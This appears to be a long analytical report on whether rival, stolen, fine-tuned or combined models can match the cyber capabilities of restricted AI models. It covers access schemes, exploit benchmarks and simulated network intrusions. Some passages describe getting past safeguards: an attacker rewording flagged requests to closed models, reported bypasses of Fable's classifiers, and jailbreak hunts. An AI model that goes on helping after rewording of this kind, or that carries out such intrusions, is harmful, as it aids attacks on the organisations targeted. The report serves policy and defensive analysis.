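# Can theft, fine-tuning or combined weaker models match a restricted AI model's cyber capabilities?

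## Restricted cyber models and what they can do

A restricted AI model is a model, or a version of one with fewer safeguards, that its developer offers only to users it has vetted. In cybersecurity, the practice dates mainly from 2026. In April of that year, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced a model so good at breaking into software that it would not sell it to the public. It gave the model to about fifty organisations, most of which build or maintain software that many others depend on. A week later OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, reserved a version of one of its models for vetted security specialists. Anthropic reasoned that restricting its model would give defenders time to repair their systems before attackers had anything as good. Critics reply that attackers do not need vetted access, because a rival may build an equally capable model, a thief may copy the restricted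 one, and someone with a weaker model may train it further or combine it with others. The strength of this objection depends on how much more capable the restricted model is than the models already available to attackers.

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker could use, and an exploit is a program or input that makes use of it. For example, a door keypad might have a fault that makes it restart after a certain sequence of presses. That fault is a vulnerability, and a sequence that makes the keypad restart with the bolt drawn back is an exploit. An AI model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who has them can run the model and alter it. The maker of a closed model keeps the weights private and offers access through a service, where it can refuse users. The maker of an open-weight model publishes the weights, and can then no longer control who uses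 them. A harness is everything set up around the model to help it do a task, such as tools, a list of targets to try next, and a way to check that an exploit really worked. Cyber uplift is how much more an attacker or defender can do with a model than with the best help otherwise available, so even a very capable model provides no uplift if another available model can do the same.

### Who may use the models

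Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, along with a programme to give other organisations access to it. In *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company named eleven launch partners, including Microsoft, Google, Apple, the chipmaker NVIDIA, the security firm CrowdStrike, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. It said it had also extended access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. All of them were to use the model to defend their own and open-source code. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits, after which partners would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens (tokens are the word fragments used to measure usage). The company did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available, but hoped to offer models of the same class to everyone once it had safeguards that could block the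 most dangerous outputs.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the technical document published with the model, states in a footnote that the decision to restrict access did not stem from the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its own rulebook for dangerous capabilities. Automatic monitors called classifiers check partners' requests for signs of misuse. They distinguish work that is almost never innocent, such as writing computer worms, from work that both attackers and defenders do, such as exploit development or bug-hunting. Anthropic chose not to block partners' requests when a classifier fires, so the arrangement relies on vetting and monitoring, and hardly at all on refusals. Access had widened to several hundred organisations by June, according to TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic launches derivative version of Mythos model with Claude Fable 5*.

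OpenAI took a different approach, vetting users through a scheme called Trusted Access for Cyber, which it had started in February. On the day of the Glasswing launch, Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reported, citing an unnamed source, that OpenAI was finishing a model similar to Mythos for release through that scheme. A week later, in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), OpenAI opened the scheme to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams. It reserved GPT-5.4-Cyber for the highest tiers. This model is a version of the public GPT-5.4 that OpenAI fine-tuned (trained further) to refuse less and to analyse compiled programs without their source code. OpenAI also gave it to the American and British government institutes that test AI systems.

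OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes three levels of access as of 7 May. Ordinary GPT-5.5 declines to write an exploit for a published flaw. For vetted defenders, the same model writes the exploit so that they can check a repair in a test environment, but it will not try the exploit on a live system. GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI offers to a smaller group under stronger verification, will also run exploits on live systems for authorised penetration tests. OpenAI trained it mainly to be more permissive and did not intend it to be significantly more capable than GPT-5.5. The restrictions therefore mainly limit which requests the model will carry out, and anyone who got past the refusals in the publicly sold GPT-5.5 would have most of what the vetted users have.

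### One model, two sets of safeguards

Mythos Preview, by contrast, was released with no public access in any form. Two months later, on 9 June, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 for everyone and Claude Mythos 5 for Glasswing partners, both using the same underlying model. When Fable's classifiers detect a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an apparent attempt at distillation (training another model on Fable's outputs), an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Anthropic said this happens in fewer than 5% of sessions. Mythos 5 runs without the cyber safeguards, and the company described it as comparable to Mythos Preview or somewhat stronger, at less than half the price.

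Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours attacking the safeguards in a paid bug hunt without finding a universal jailbreak, meaning a method that unlocks all the blocked abilities, although the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short trial. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to rule such methods out, and aims to make them slow and expensive. Three days after the launch, the US government ordered the company to cut off all foreign nationals, which in practice meant switching both models off for everybody. In Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company said it understood the cause to be a reported bypass of Fable's safeguards. By its account, the bypass provided no uplift, because the demonstration it had reviewed turned up only a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could find without any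 bypass. Both models later returned.

Since then access has loosened in steps. In August, Anthropic let business customers use Mythos 5 to scan their code through a product called Claude Security (*Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, 2026). They receive a list of flaws and suggested repairs but cannot send the model other requests. On 6 October Anthropic opened an expanded Cyber Verification Program with three tiers and said that Glasswing members would move into its Specialized Access tier. The program's models include Mythos 5.1. The current pair dates from 9 November. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) confirms that they too are one model. Fable 5.2 has strong cyber and biology safeguards and is open to all users, while organisations apply for Mythos 5.2.

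In April, a would-be attacker had to get hold of a model available only to vetted users. Now anyone with an account can send requests to the same weights, and the restriction depends partly on classifiers, which are separate AI systems placed in front of the model. Someone who stole Fable's weights would therefore also have Mythos's weights, very likely without the classifiers.

### Finding, proving, exploiting, attacking

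Hacking covers at least four tasks, and a model can be good at one and very poor at another. Finding a flaw means noticing that something in the code looks wrong. Confirming the flaw means making the program fail on demand. Building an exploit means using that failure to take control of the program. Carrying out a whole attack means breaking into a network, reaching the right machine and getting the files out, which involves dozens of steps on several machines.

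The first two tasks depend a good deal on the software around the model. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple harness that puts the program and its source code in an isolated environment and asks the model to find a vulnerability. The model reads the code, identifies possible vulnerabilities and runs the program to test them. To spread the search, the model first ranks the files by how likely they are to contain a vulnerability, and separate copies then start on the highest-ranked files. A final copy judges whether each reported vulnerability is real and important. For errors in how a program handles memory, a standard tool can check the reports almost automatically. The team used an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, to send 112 reports of memory errors to the makers of the Firefox browser, and all of them were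 genuine.

A proven flaw may still be of little use to an attacker. Mythos Preview found a 16-year-old error in FFmpeg, a widely used video library. Automated tests had run the faulty line of code five million times without detecting the error. Carlini and colleagues thought it would be hard to turn into a working exploit. In another case, the model found a serious flaw in the software that separates customers' machines in a data centre, but tried to exploit it and failed.

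The team nonetheless saw the sharpest change in exploit-building. A month earlier, Anthropic had described Opus 4.6 as much better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them. Engineers at the company with no security training asked Mythos Preview in the evening to find a serious flaw and had a complete exploit the next morning. Anthropic did not train the model specifically for these abilities and attributes them to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy, which other developers are also working on for commercial reasons.

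### The scores to match

Three sets of results measure the gap. The first comes from Anthropic's own tests. The second comes from outside benchmarks, which Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) reported in May in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*. The third comes from the British government's trials, reported in the AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

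| Test | Task | Mythos Preview | Best comparison | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | Reproduce a known flaw from a description | 0.83 | 0.67 (Opus 4.6) | Anthropic |
| Firefox 147 | Build an exploit from known crashes | 181 successes | 2 in several hundred attempts (Opus 4.6) | Carlini and colleagues |
| ExploitBench | Build an exploit, given the flaw's repair | full control on 21 of 41 flaws | 0 of 41 on the same harness | Cheng and colleagues |
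| ExploitGym | Build an exploit within two hours | 157 of 898 | 15 of 898 (Opus 4.6) | Cheng and colleagues |
| Expert-level narrow tasks | Break into a prepared system | 73% | no success by any model before April 2025 | AI Security Institute |
| "The Last Ones" | Take over a simulated company network | 3 of 10 runs complete; 22 of 32 steps on average | no run complete; 16 steps (Opus 4.6) | AI Security Institute |

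CyberGym contains 1,507 tasks from real open-source projects. Each task gives the model a general description of a known flaw and asks it to reproduce the flaw. The improvement over Opus 4.6 is about 240 tasks, which is solid but not dramatic. Because the model starts with a hint, a high score is weak evidence that it could find the same flaw in code nobody had pointed it to.

The Firefox result is the most quoted and needs the most careful interpretation. Anthropic gave the models crashes in the part of the browser that runs web pages' code, and left out the sandbox, which normally keeps a hijacked page from reaching the rest of the computer. Almost every successful run relied on the same two flaws. When Anthropic removed those two, Mythos Preview still beat its predecessors. Over both versions of the test, it used four distinct flaws, while Opus 4.6 could use only one, unreliably. The 181-to-two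 ratio is much more striking than four to one, but it mostly measures reliability, which still matters a lot to an attacker who may get only one try.

ExploitBench is a stricter test, which Seunghyun Lee and David Brumley, of Carnegie Mellon University and the security company Bugcrowd, built from 41 since-repaired flaws in V8, the engine that runs web code in Chrome and Edge. The model receives the vulnerable program and the official repair, so the benchmark does not test whether it can find the flaw. Automatic checks score 16 capabilities across five ascending tiers. The bottom tiers require little more than reaching or triggering the flaw. At the top tier, the model can run any code inside V8, which in a browser amounts to taking over a tab. Older models could not get past V8's internal sandbox. Only one other entry on the public scoreboard reached the top tier, on two flaws, and it used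 a proprietary harness. Anthropic ran its own models, and Lee and Brumley checked the transcripts.

ExploitGym sets the same kind of task for 898 repaired flaws in many open-source projects, in V8, and in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on most servers. Even with several standard defences switched off in the baseline setting, Mythos Preview failed on more than four-fifths of the tasks within the time limit, and one other model in the comparison could also frequently write kernel exploits. Mythos Preview's lead is smaller still on SCONE-bench, where models steal simulated funds from smart contracts, the programs that hold and move cryptocurrency. It took $35 million, about 75% more than the next-best model Anthropic tested.

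The AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on narrow tasks and cyber ranges. The narrow tasks are capture-the-flag challenges, each testing a particular skill, in which the model must break into a prepared system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The cyber ranges are simulated networks on which the model attempts a whole attack. One range, "The Last Ones", is a corporate network with 32 steps from first reconnaissance to full takeover, which AISI estimates would take a human about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it. The model failed on another range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates industrial control systems, but it got stuck in the section with ordinary office computers, so the failure is weak evidence about its skill with industrial equipment.

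The ranges are easier than real targets because they have no active defenders, lack much of the usual defensive software, and impose no penalty on a model for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own once it had a foothold inside, but declined to say whether it could attack a well-defended one. But scores were still rising when the runs reached their limit of 100 million tokens, so an attacker who could afford more tokens could expect better results.

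In May, AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10 (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). A substitute that equals the April scores therefore matches the model as Anthropic first announced it, but is behind the version its partners have now. Most of the figures above compare Mythos Preview with Anthropic's own previous model, but uplift depends on the best tool anyone can get from any source. By June, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), sceptics were pointing out that GPT-5.5, which OpenAI had put on general sale in April, performed on a par with Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks.

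## The argument that restricting one model does not contain its capabilities

The sceptics' point about GPT-5.5 belongs to a broader argument, which has four premises and a conclusion.

1. An attacker needs a capability, and does not care which model supplies it. If another system can carry out the same attack, being refused the restricted model costs the attacker nothing.
2. At least four routes lead to the capability without the developer's permission:
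   - *parallel development*: another company trains a model that is just as good and sells it or publishes the weights;
   - *theft*: someone copies the weights, trains another model on the restricted model's outputs, or gets in through a vetted user's access;
   - *fine-tuning*: someone trains a weaker model further on cyber tasks;
   - *combination*: someone links several weaker models, or many copies of one, in one harness.
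3. The developer can slow some of these routes but cannot close all of them.
4. At least one of them will succeed before long.

Therefore restricting one model delays the spread of its capabilities and does not contain them.

Hardly anyone disputes this conclusion. Anthropic conceded in its April announcement that "it will not be long before such capabilities proliferate". Just Security's *Too Dangerous to Deploy*, which is fairly sympathetic to restricted release, says that it "only buys time". The article predicts that OpenAI and Google will build similar models and that Chinese companies will catch up, partly by distillation. It also reports that one group had already gained access to Mythos through one of Anthropic's suppliers. The main disagreement is about a stronger conclusion, that the delay is too short, or too harmful to defenders, to be worthwhile. That conclusion needs further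 premises about how long the delay lasts and what people do with it.

In the simplest version of the argument, containment lasts only until one route succeeds, so having several routes matters even if each is unlikely to work. If each of the four routes had a 20% chance of succeeding within six months, independently of the others, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59%. With the same individual odds, the real figure would be lower because the routes are not independent. A better open-weight model from a rival is also a better starting point for fine-tuning and a better component for a combination, so the routes would tend to succeed together.

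The fastest route to the restricted model's capabilities also differs between attackers. A government that stole the weights would have good reason not to share them, so a theft could give one intelligence service those capabilities while criminal gangs still lacked them. If someone published equally capable open weights, anyone with the hardware to run them would have the capabilities too.

### How much advantage is left

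For a given attack, attacker and budget, the remaining uplift at time *t* is

U(*t*) = P(success with the restricted model) − P(success with the best unrestricted alternative at *t*).

If an attacker would succeed 60% of the time with the restricted model and 40% of the time with the best alternative available today, the restriction reduces the attacker's chance of success by 20 percentage points. The alternative may be a single model, a combination of models, or a skilled person with older tools.

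The British trials give a rough example. AISI reported in May that GPT-5.5 finished 3 of 10 runs on the 32-step company network. The April version of Mythos Preview had also finished 3 of 10, so by that measure the remaining uplift was zero within weeks of the announcement. The newer version of Mythos Preview finished 6 of 10, which puts the uplift at 30 percentage points, but with only ten runs for each model, a difference of that size could easily be luck. An outside attacker would also have to get past GPT-5.5's refusals, which would lower the second term, the success rate with GPT-5.5.

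The example shows that the restricted model can improve too. Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, distinguishes policies aimed at the frontier, meaning the best model at the time, from policies aimed at a fixed level of capability. The cost of training the best model keeps rising, but the cost of reproducing any given level of performance falls steeply once someone has achieved it. Anthropic could therefore stay ahead indefinitely and still fail to keep others from matching what Mythos Preview could do in April. The fixed level matters more for most potential victims. A hospital's unpatched server is in danger as soon as attackers have a model good enough to break into it, even if the newest restricted model is much better.

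Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues had already proposed a similar subtraction for open-weight models in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). They defined marginal risk as the additional risk that open models create compared with closed models or older technology such as web search. Their framework has six steps: name the threat and the attacker, establish how much of the harm already happens, list the existing defences, look for evidence of extra risk, ask how easily new defences could deal with it, and state the assumptions. They checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete.

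Marginal risk, which is what a release would add to attackers' means, is similar to remaining uplift (U), which is what a restriction still withholds from them. But U covers only the chance of success, while the marginal risk framework also includes how many people would try, how much damage a success would do, and how defenders would respond.

Kapoor and colleagues applied the framework to automated vulnerability detection and rated the marginal risk of open models as low. Their rating assumed that defenders would continue to have better access to the best tools and would invest in using them, and that the balance between attack and defence would not change greatly as models improved. Projects like Glasswing are an attempt to secure that better access by policy. The rating dates from early 2024, when the team knew of no malicious user who had automated bug-finding with an open model, so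 it is poor evidence about models of the Mythos class.

A comparison made on one day also goes out of date. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) says that an open model adds little risk if it only repeats what is already cheap and accessible, but that a comparison at release does not settle how much harm will follow, because users can fine-tune the model afterwards. The second term of the formula can therefore rise without anyone releasing a new model. Small increases also add up. If five releases each raise attackers' chances by five percentage points, the total rise is 25 points, even though each release looks harmless compared with the one before.

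### What counts as a match

People who say that another system "matches" Mythos may mean at least three different things.

The least demanding kind of match is when another system can find the same flaws. In June, security leaders signed an open letter against the US order that had cut off Anthropic's models. According to iTnews' *Security leaders say lift export controls for Anthropic's Mythos-class models*, the letter called such capabilities far from unique and named GPT-5.5, Anthropic's Opus and Sonnet, and the Chinese model Kimi 2.7 as comparable. Many signatories said they used other models for security audits every day. This is good evidence that experts can do useful work with those models, but it doesn't show how many tries they need or how much the results depend on their own skill.

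Cost and reliability are harder to match. The other system must find the same flaws at a similar price, with a similar number of misses and false positives (sound code reported as vulnerable). Schneier on Security's *Mythos Sets the World on Edge* points out that a model that finds hundreds of flaws accurately is a very different tool from one that mixes them with thousands of false positives, which skilled people must then sort through. The same article complains that outsiders did not know the false-positive rate of Mythos's unfiltered output. Without that rate, it is hard to say what a rival would have to match.

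The most demanding standard is a match in attacks, which means that the same kind of attacker can complete the same attacks with either system. Anthropic engineers with no security training used Mythos to get a working exploit overnight, so a system that produces the same exploit only when a specialist uses it does not match Mythos in this sense. Cheng and colleagues write that the company's main concern was the model's ability to turn flaws into the building blocks of exploits and combine those into complete attack chains, rather than its ability to find flaws.

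Weaker systems that find the same bugs as the restricted model already help a software maker, who can repair a flaw without building an exploit. A criminal with little training would get much use only from systems that match the model's attacks. Both sides may be right, since critics could show that weaker systems find the same bugs while Anthropic shows that its model does something with those bugs that the weaker systems cannot.

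### Small gaps over long attacks

Two models that are nearly equal on single steps can differ greatly in how often they complete a whole attack. Suppose an attack has 32 steps, as the one on AISI's simulated company network does, and the model must get every one right. If it succeeds at each step with probability *p*, independently of the others, it completes the attack with probability *p*³². In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) use the same assumptions to calculate that the chance of success drops to a chosen level *s* after about ln *s* / ln *p* steps.

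| Success per step | All 32 steps | Longest chain with at least even odds | At least one full success in ten runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 52% | 34 steps | over 99% |
| 95% | 19% | 13 steps | 88% |
| 90% | 3% | 6 steps | 29% |

Models scoring 98% and 90% would look close on a test of single skills, but the first would complete the whole attack about fifteen times as often as the second. Finishing 3 runs in 10 corresponds to a success rate of about 96% per step, and finishing 6 in 10 to about 98%, so a gain of two percentage points per step would be enough to explain the whole improvement between the two versions of Mythos Preview.

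This model assumes that any error ends the attack, but in real attacks an agent can often see that a step has failed and try again. With one independent retry at each step, the 90% success rate per step becomes 99%, and the chance of completing all 32 steps rises from 3% to 72%. A failed attempt has little consequence on AISI's undefended ranges, but on a network with alert defenders it may end the attack, and the chance of success would be closer to the original 3%.

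The steps also differ in difficulty. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the 32-step network as a chain grouped into nine milestones, and a model that lacks a skill needed for one step in a chain will stop there every time. In the published scores, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average but finished none of its ten runs. If all steps were equally hard, a model with that average would finish about one run in five. It would still finish none of ten about one time in eleven by chance, so this result is only weak evidence that difficulty varies.

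A model's success rate can also fall as a task goes on. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words, each with a number, and had them keep a running total as more words came in. The task needed no planning or outside knowledge. Most of the models were almost perfectly accurate on the first step, but even the best in that experiment, Qwen3-32B, dropped below 50% accuracy within 15 turns. When the team planted mistakes in the record of earlier turns, accuracy on later turns fell further. Larger models were still affected by these mistakes, but models that reasoned before answering were not.

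*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) found a related weakness in two open reasoning models. In all four experiments, asking for twice as many steps lowered accuracy on the early steps that both versions of the task shared. Success rates from short tests may therefore overstate how well models would do in long attacks. However, the experiments used two artificial tasks, neither of which involved hacking.

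### Many cheap tries

An attacker can make up for a weaker model's low success rate by running it repeatedly. A model that succeeds one time in ten has a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of succeeding at least once in ten independent tries, and a 90% chance in 22. If each try costs a tenth as much as a try with a stronger model that succeeds 60% of the time, ten tries with the weaker model are slightly more likely to succeed than one try with the stronger model, for the same price.

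*Large Language Monkeys* (2024) found that where a computer can check the answers, many samples from a weaker model could beat a single sample from a stronger one, sometimes at lower cost. Without an automatic check, the usual methods of picking the best answer stopped improving after about 100 samples. Taking more samples makes it more likely that one of them is correct, but does not make the correct one easier to recognise. *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026) states this distinction formally.

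Repeated tries can raise a weaker model's accuracy only to a limit if the check on its answers sometimes passes wrong ones. Suppose a model is right one time in ten, and a checker passes every right answer and one wrong answer in twenty. Out of 1,000 answers, the checker passes 100 right ones and 45 wrong ones, so an answer that passes is right 69% of the time. More tries do not change that percentage, so the model cannot match a stronger one that is right 75% of the time on its first attempt. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) found this pattern on two sets of programming problems, where weaker models produced more solutions that passed the standard tests but failed stricter ones. When each false success carried a penalty, the best number of tries was often below ten.

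How far this limits an attacker depends on the task. Building an exploit has a nearly perfect check, since the attacker either gains control of the test machine or does not. Memory errors are also easy to confirm. A flaw in a program's logic, such as a missing permission check, may not cause a crash that a tool can detect, so somebody has to judge whether the report is right. Repeated attempts should therefore narrow the gap most in exploit-building, where Mythos Preview's lead was largest, provided the weaker model occasionally succeeds.

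In practice, tries at the same task are not independent. Zhao cites an analysis of repeated runs collected by METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI agents can handle. An agent's runs at a task all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent. In the extreme case, a model with a 10% average success rate always succeeds on one target in ten and never on the other nine, so ten tries are no better than one. The true chance of success in ten tries therefore lies between 10%, the worst case, and the 65% that assumes independence.

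A model may succeed reliably only at tasks much shorter than those it sometimes completes. In METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the tasks that models completed 80% of the time were four to six times shorter than those they completed half the time. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) calculates that they would be only about three times shorter if the risk of failure were constant for each minute of work. The difference may be larger because some tasks are much harder for models than others of the same length.

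A model that can break into only one in ten targets is more useful to a ransomware gang than to a spy service that wants access to one particular ministry. The gang will take any victim, so it can run the model against a thousand companies and settle for the hundred it can break into. The spy service needs the model to work against the ministry, and it may not be able to.

### Is a delay worth having?

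Tom Uren, who writes the newsletter Seriously Risky Business, argued in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (26 June 2026) that the debate is already over because open-weight models are good enough for ordinary hacking and their guardrails are easy to remove. Uren cites an evaluation of Kimi 2.5, which was released within about two months of the best closed models of the time. It was competitive with them on structured cyber tasks but worse at finding and exploiting flaws.

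Uren also describes a hacker of doubtful skill who used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to break into at least 14 companies, often with vague instructions. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one violation of its rules and Opus flagged nine, and each time the hacker reworded the request and continued. Uren believes the hacker could now do as well with Qwen 3.6, an open-weight model, running on his own machine. Governments should therefore prepare for everyone to have a model as good as Mythos 5 on their own computer, by securing systems instead of banning exports or demanding stronger guardrails.

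The hacking case shows that a low-skilled attacker can do real damage without a restricted model. But he used closed models, so the case is evidence that guardrails are weak. The claim about Qwen is Uren's own judgement, and Uren grants that attackers cannot tell an open-weight model to run a whole campaign by itself. For routine break-ins, a restricted model may well add almost nothing to what attackers can already do. The case for restricting Mythos rested instead on new exploits for well-defended software, where Kimi 2.5 was still behind.

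In Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, written the week Mythos Preview appeared, Nathan Lambert argued that even publishing the weights would not give everyone the capability, because far more people can download a very large model than can run it. Lambert's rough guess was that running one would cost about $10,000 a day. The second term in the formula therefore depends heavily on the attacker's budget, and U can be zero for a government and large for a teenager.

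Lambert called it a blessing that open models usually take six to eighteen months to reproduce a closed model's abilities, and opposed any general ban on open models. In the essay, Lambert acknowledged large uncertainty about how much specialist knowledge went into training Mythos and how bad the world's software is. The cost argument also weakens with time if Toner is right that any fixed capability keeps getting cheaper. Lambert reassessed the position in October.

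Defenders of restriction accept that containment eventually fails, but they value the time before it does. Toner calls this time an adaptation buffer, a period in which society knows what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues had reached a similar view in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) by observing that controlling who gets AI becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows.

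A temporary lead can prevent some attacks even if the capability is never contained. Suppose U starts at 40 percentage points and falls by five points a month, reaching zero after eight months. An attacker who makes one attempt at the start of each month would have 0.40 + 0.35 + … + 0.05 = 1.8 fewer successful attacks on average. Any flaw repaired in the meantime also stays repaired, so an equally good model that arrives later cannot exploit it on an updated machine.

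The value of this second benefit depends on how many flaws there are. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, backed Glasswing in April and expected open-weight models to catch up at finding bugs in about six months. In Platformer's *Why Anthropic's new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*, Stamos describes a hopeful possibility, that there is a huge but finite number of flaws for defenders to find and fix, and a gloomy one, that every new model will reveal kinds of flaw nobody had imagined. In the first case, a few months of private access could permanently remove a good part of the danger, but in the second, defenders will need a new head start with each model.

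The buffer is also wasted if nobody installs fixes. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* reports that by late May, Anthropic had disclosed 1,596 flaws in open-source projects and maintainers had patched 97 of them, about 6%. It identifies the scarce resource as the capacity to sort reports and fix the flaws.

Who has access in the meantime also matters. Stamos, who had welcomed Glasswing, led the June letter against the government's order. The letter argued that the cut-off hurt defenders more than attackers, according to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026). Welcoming Glasswing and opposing the order are consistent, because a delay helps only if defenders can use the model while attackers cannot. CEPS (2026), a European think tank, makes the same complaint about Glasswing, which gave early access to companies as large as Amazon, Apple and Nvidia.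 Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* goes further, arguing that restricting access does more harm than good in the long run, partly because it concentrates power and leaves other countries dependent on American permission.

Toner and Uren disagree less than their titles suggest, since both want governments to put most of their effort into securing systems. Toner also wants modest measures to slow the spread, while Uren calls keeping dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle". Toner identifies the development that would most damage the case for delay, which is a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking. Better fine-tuning or a better way of combining models could do that, and the buffer would then end even if no one had released or stolen a new model.

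## Evaluations comparing open-weight and rival models with restricted ones

Of the four routes, parallel development is the easiest to measure, because a tester can give several models the same tasks. AISI has done this repeatedly since April. Its tests of closed rivals show how long a capability stays with one company, while those of open-weight models show how soon attackers can run an equally capable model on their own machines, where no company can refuse their requests or monitor what they do.

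### Closed rivals

On 30 April, 23 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, AISI published results showing that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 nearly matched it. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported that GPT-5.5 completed the 32-step company network "The Last Ones" in 2 of 10 runs, against 3 of 10 for Mythos Preview, and did better than Mythos Preview on a range of capture-the-flag tasks. By mid-May GPT-5.5 had also reached 3 of 10, but it probably still trailed a newer version of Mythos Preview. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reported that the newer version completed the network in 6 of 10 runs and also completed the industrial range "Cooling Tower", where GPT-5.5 failed.

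That remaining lead was gone by July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by the British institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, notes that four publicly released closed models had completed "The Last Ones", the most capable of them in 6 and 7 of 10 attempts. The evidence on GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, is thinner. In August the Chinese company Z.ai ran several models through ExploitBench, the test of building exploits for Chrome's V8 engine. Only GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 beat Z.ai's own model, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Fable 5 has the same weights as the restricted Mythos 5, so GPT-5.6 Sol was probably in the same class as Mythos 5, although a competitor's ranking is weak evidence for this.

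AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that both OpenAI models broke into it in every completed run without human help, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives the counts as 12 of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 of 11 for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's median solution took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and its fastest took a little over five hours and cost about $50. GPT-6 Astra needed 42.6 hours and $429. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its ranges before.

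AISI ran these tests with the models' cyber safeguards off, and a misconfiguration gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended. An ordinary customer would therefore get less from them. Even so, Mythos 5, the model Anthropic restricted in June, failed all 12 of its attempts at Zero Energy. By December, then, another company was selling a model that could do something Mythos 5 could not. It is unclear whether OpenAI leads overall, because AISI had not yet published a run by Mythos 5.2.

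A closed rival that matches the restricted model doesn't by itself give attackers the capability, because it has safeguards too. But attackers can choose among several companies' models and need to get past only the weakest safeguards. Some are very weak. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Far.ai, a nonprofit, found hundreds of universal jailbreaks in Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.5, although neither model led AISI's tests. A company can repair a closed model's safeguards after someone finds a flaw, but nobody can do that for weights that people have already downloaded, so open-weight models make containment harder than closed rivals do.

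### Open-weight models in the first half of 2026

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July, measures the lag by giving an open-weight model and a series of older closed models the same tasks, finding the closed model with about the same results, and counting the months between the two release dates. The testers used 70 narrow tasks, with five attempts at each and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. Eighteen of the tasks suit people with a technical background but little security knowledge, 25 suit apprentices, 19 suit practitioners with several years' experience, and eight need an expert. Each model also got ten runs on "The Last Ones", with up to 100 million tokens per run.

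The strongest open-weight model at the time was Z.ai's GLM-5.2, from June. It performed about as well on the narrow tasks, at all four difficulty levels, as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. On "The Last Ones" it got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI therefore put the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months in its internal tests of open-weight models from January to September 2025.

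This estimate applies only to the best open-weight model. DeepSeek V4-Pro, the other open-weight model in the study, was five months behind on the narrow tasks. On "The Last Ones" it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been a leading cyber model, so its lag there was longer than the headline estimate. AISI regards its cyber-range results as weaker evidence than its narrow-task results because it has only a few ranges. The range results also don't show why a model failed. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, either because it lacked a skill the next step required or because it could not sustain a long plan.

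The closed models that GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro matched were all older than Mythos Preview. AISI warned that its result did not predict whether open-weight models would reproduce the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in the spring.

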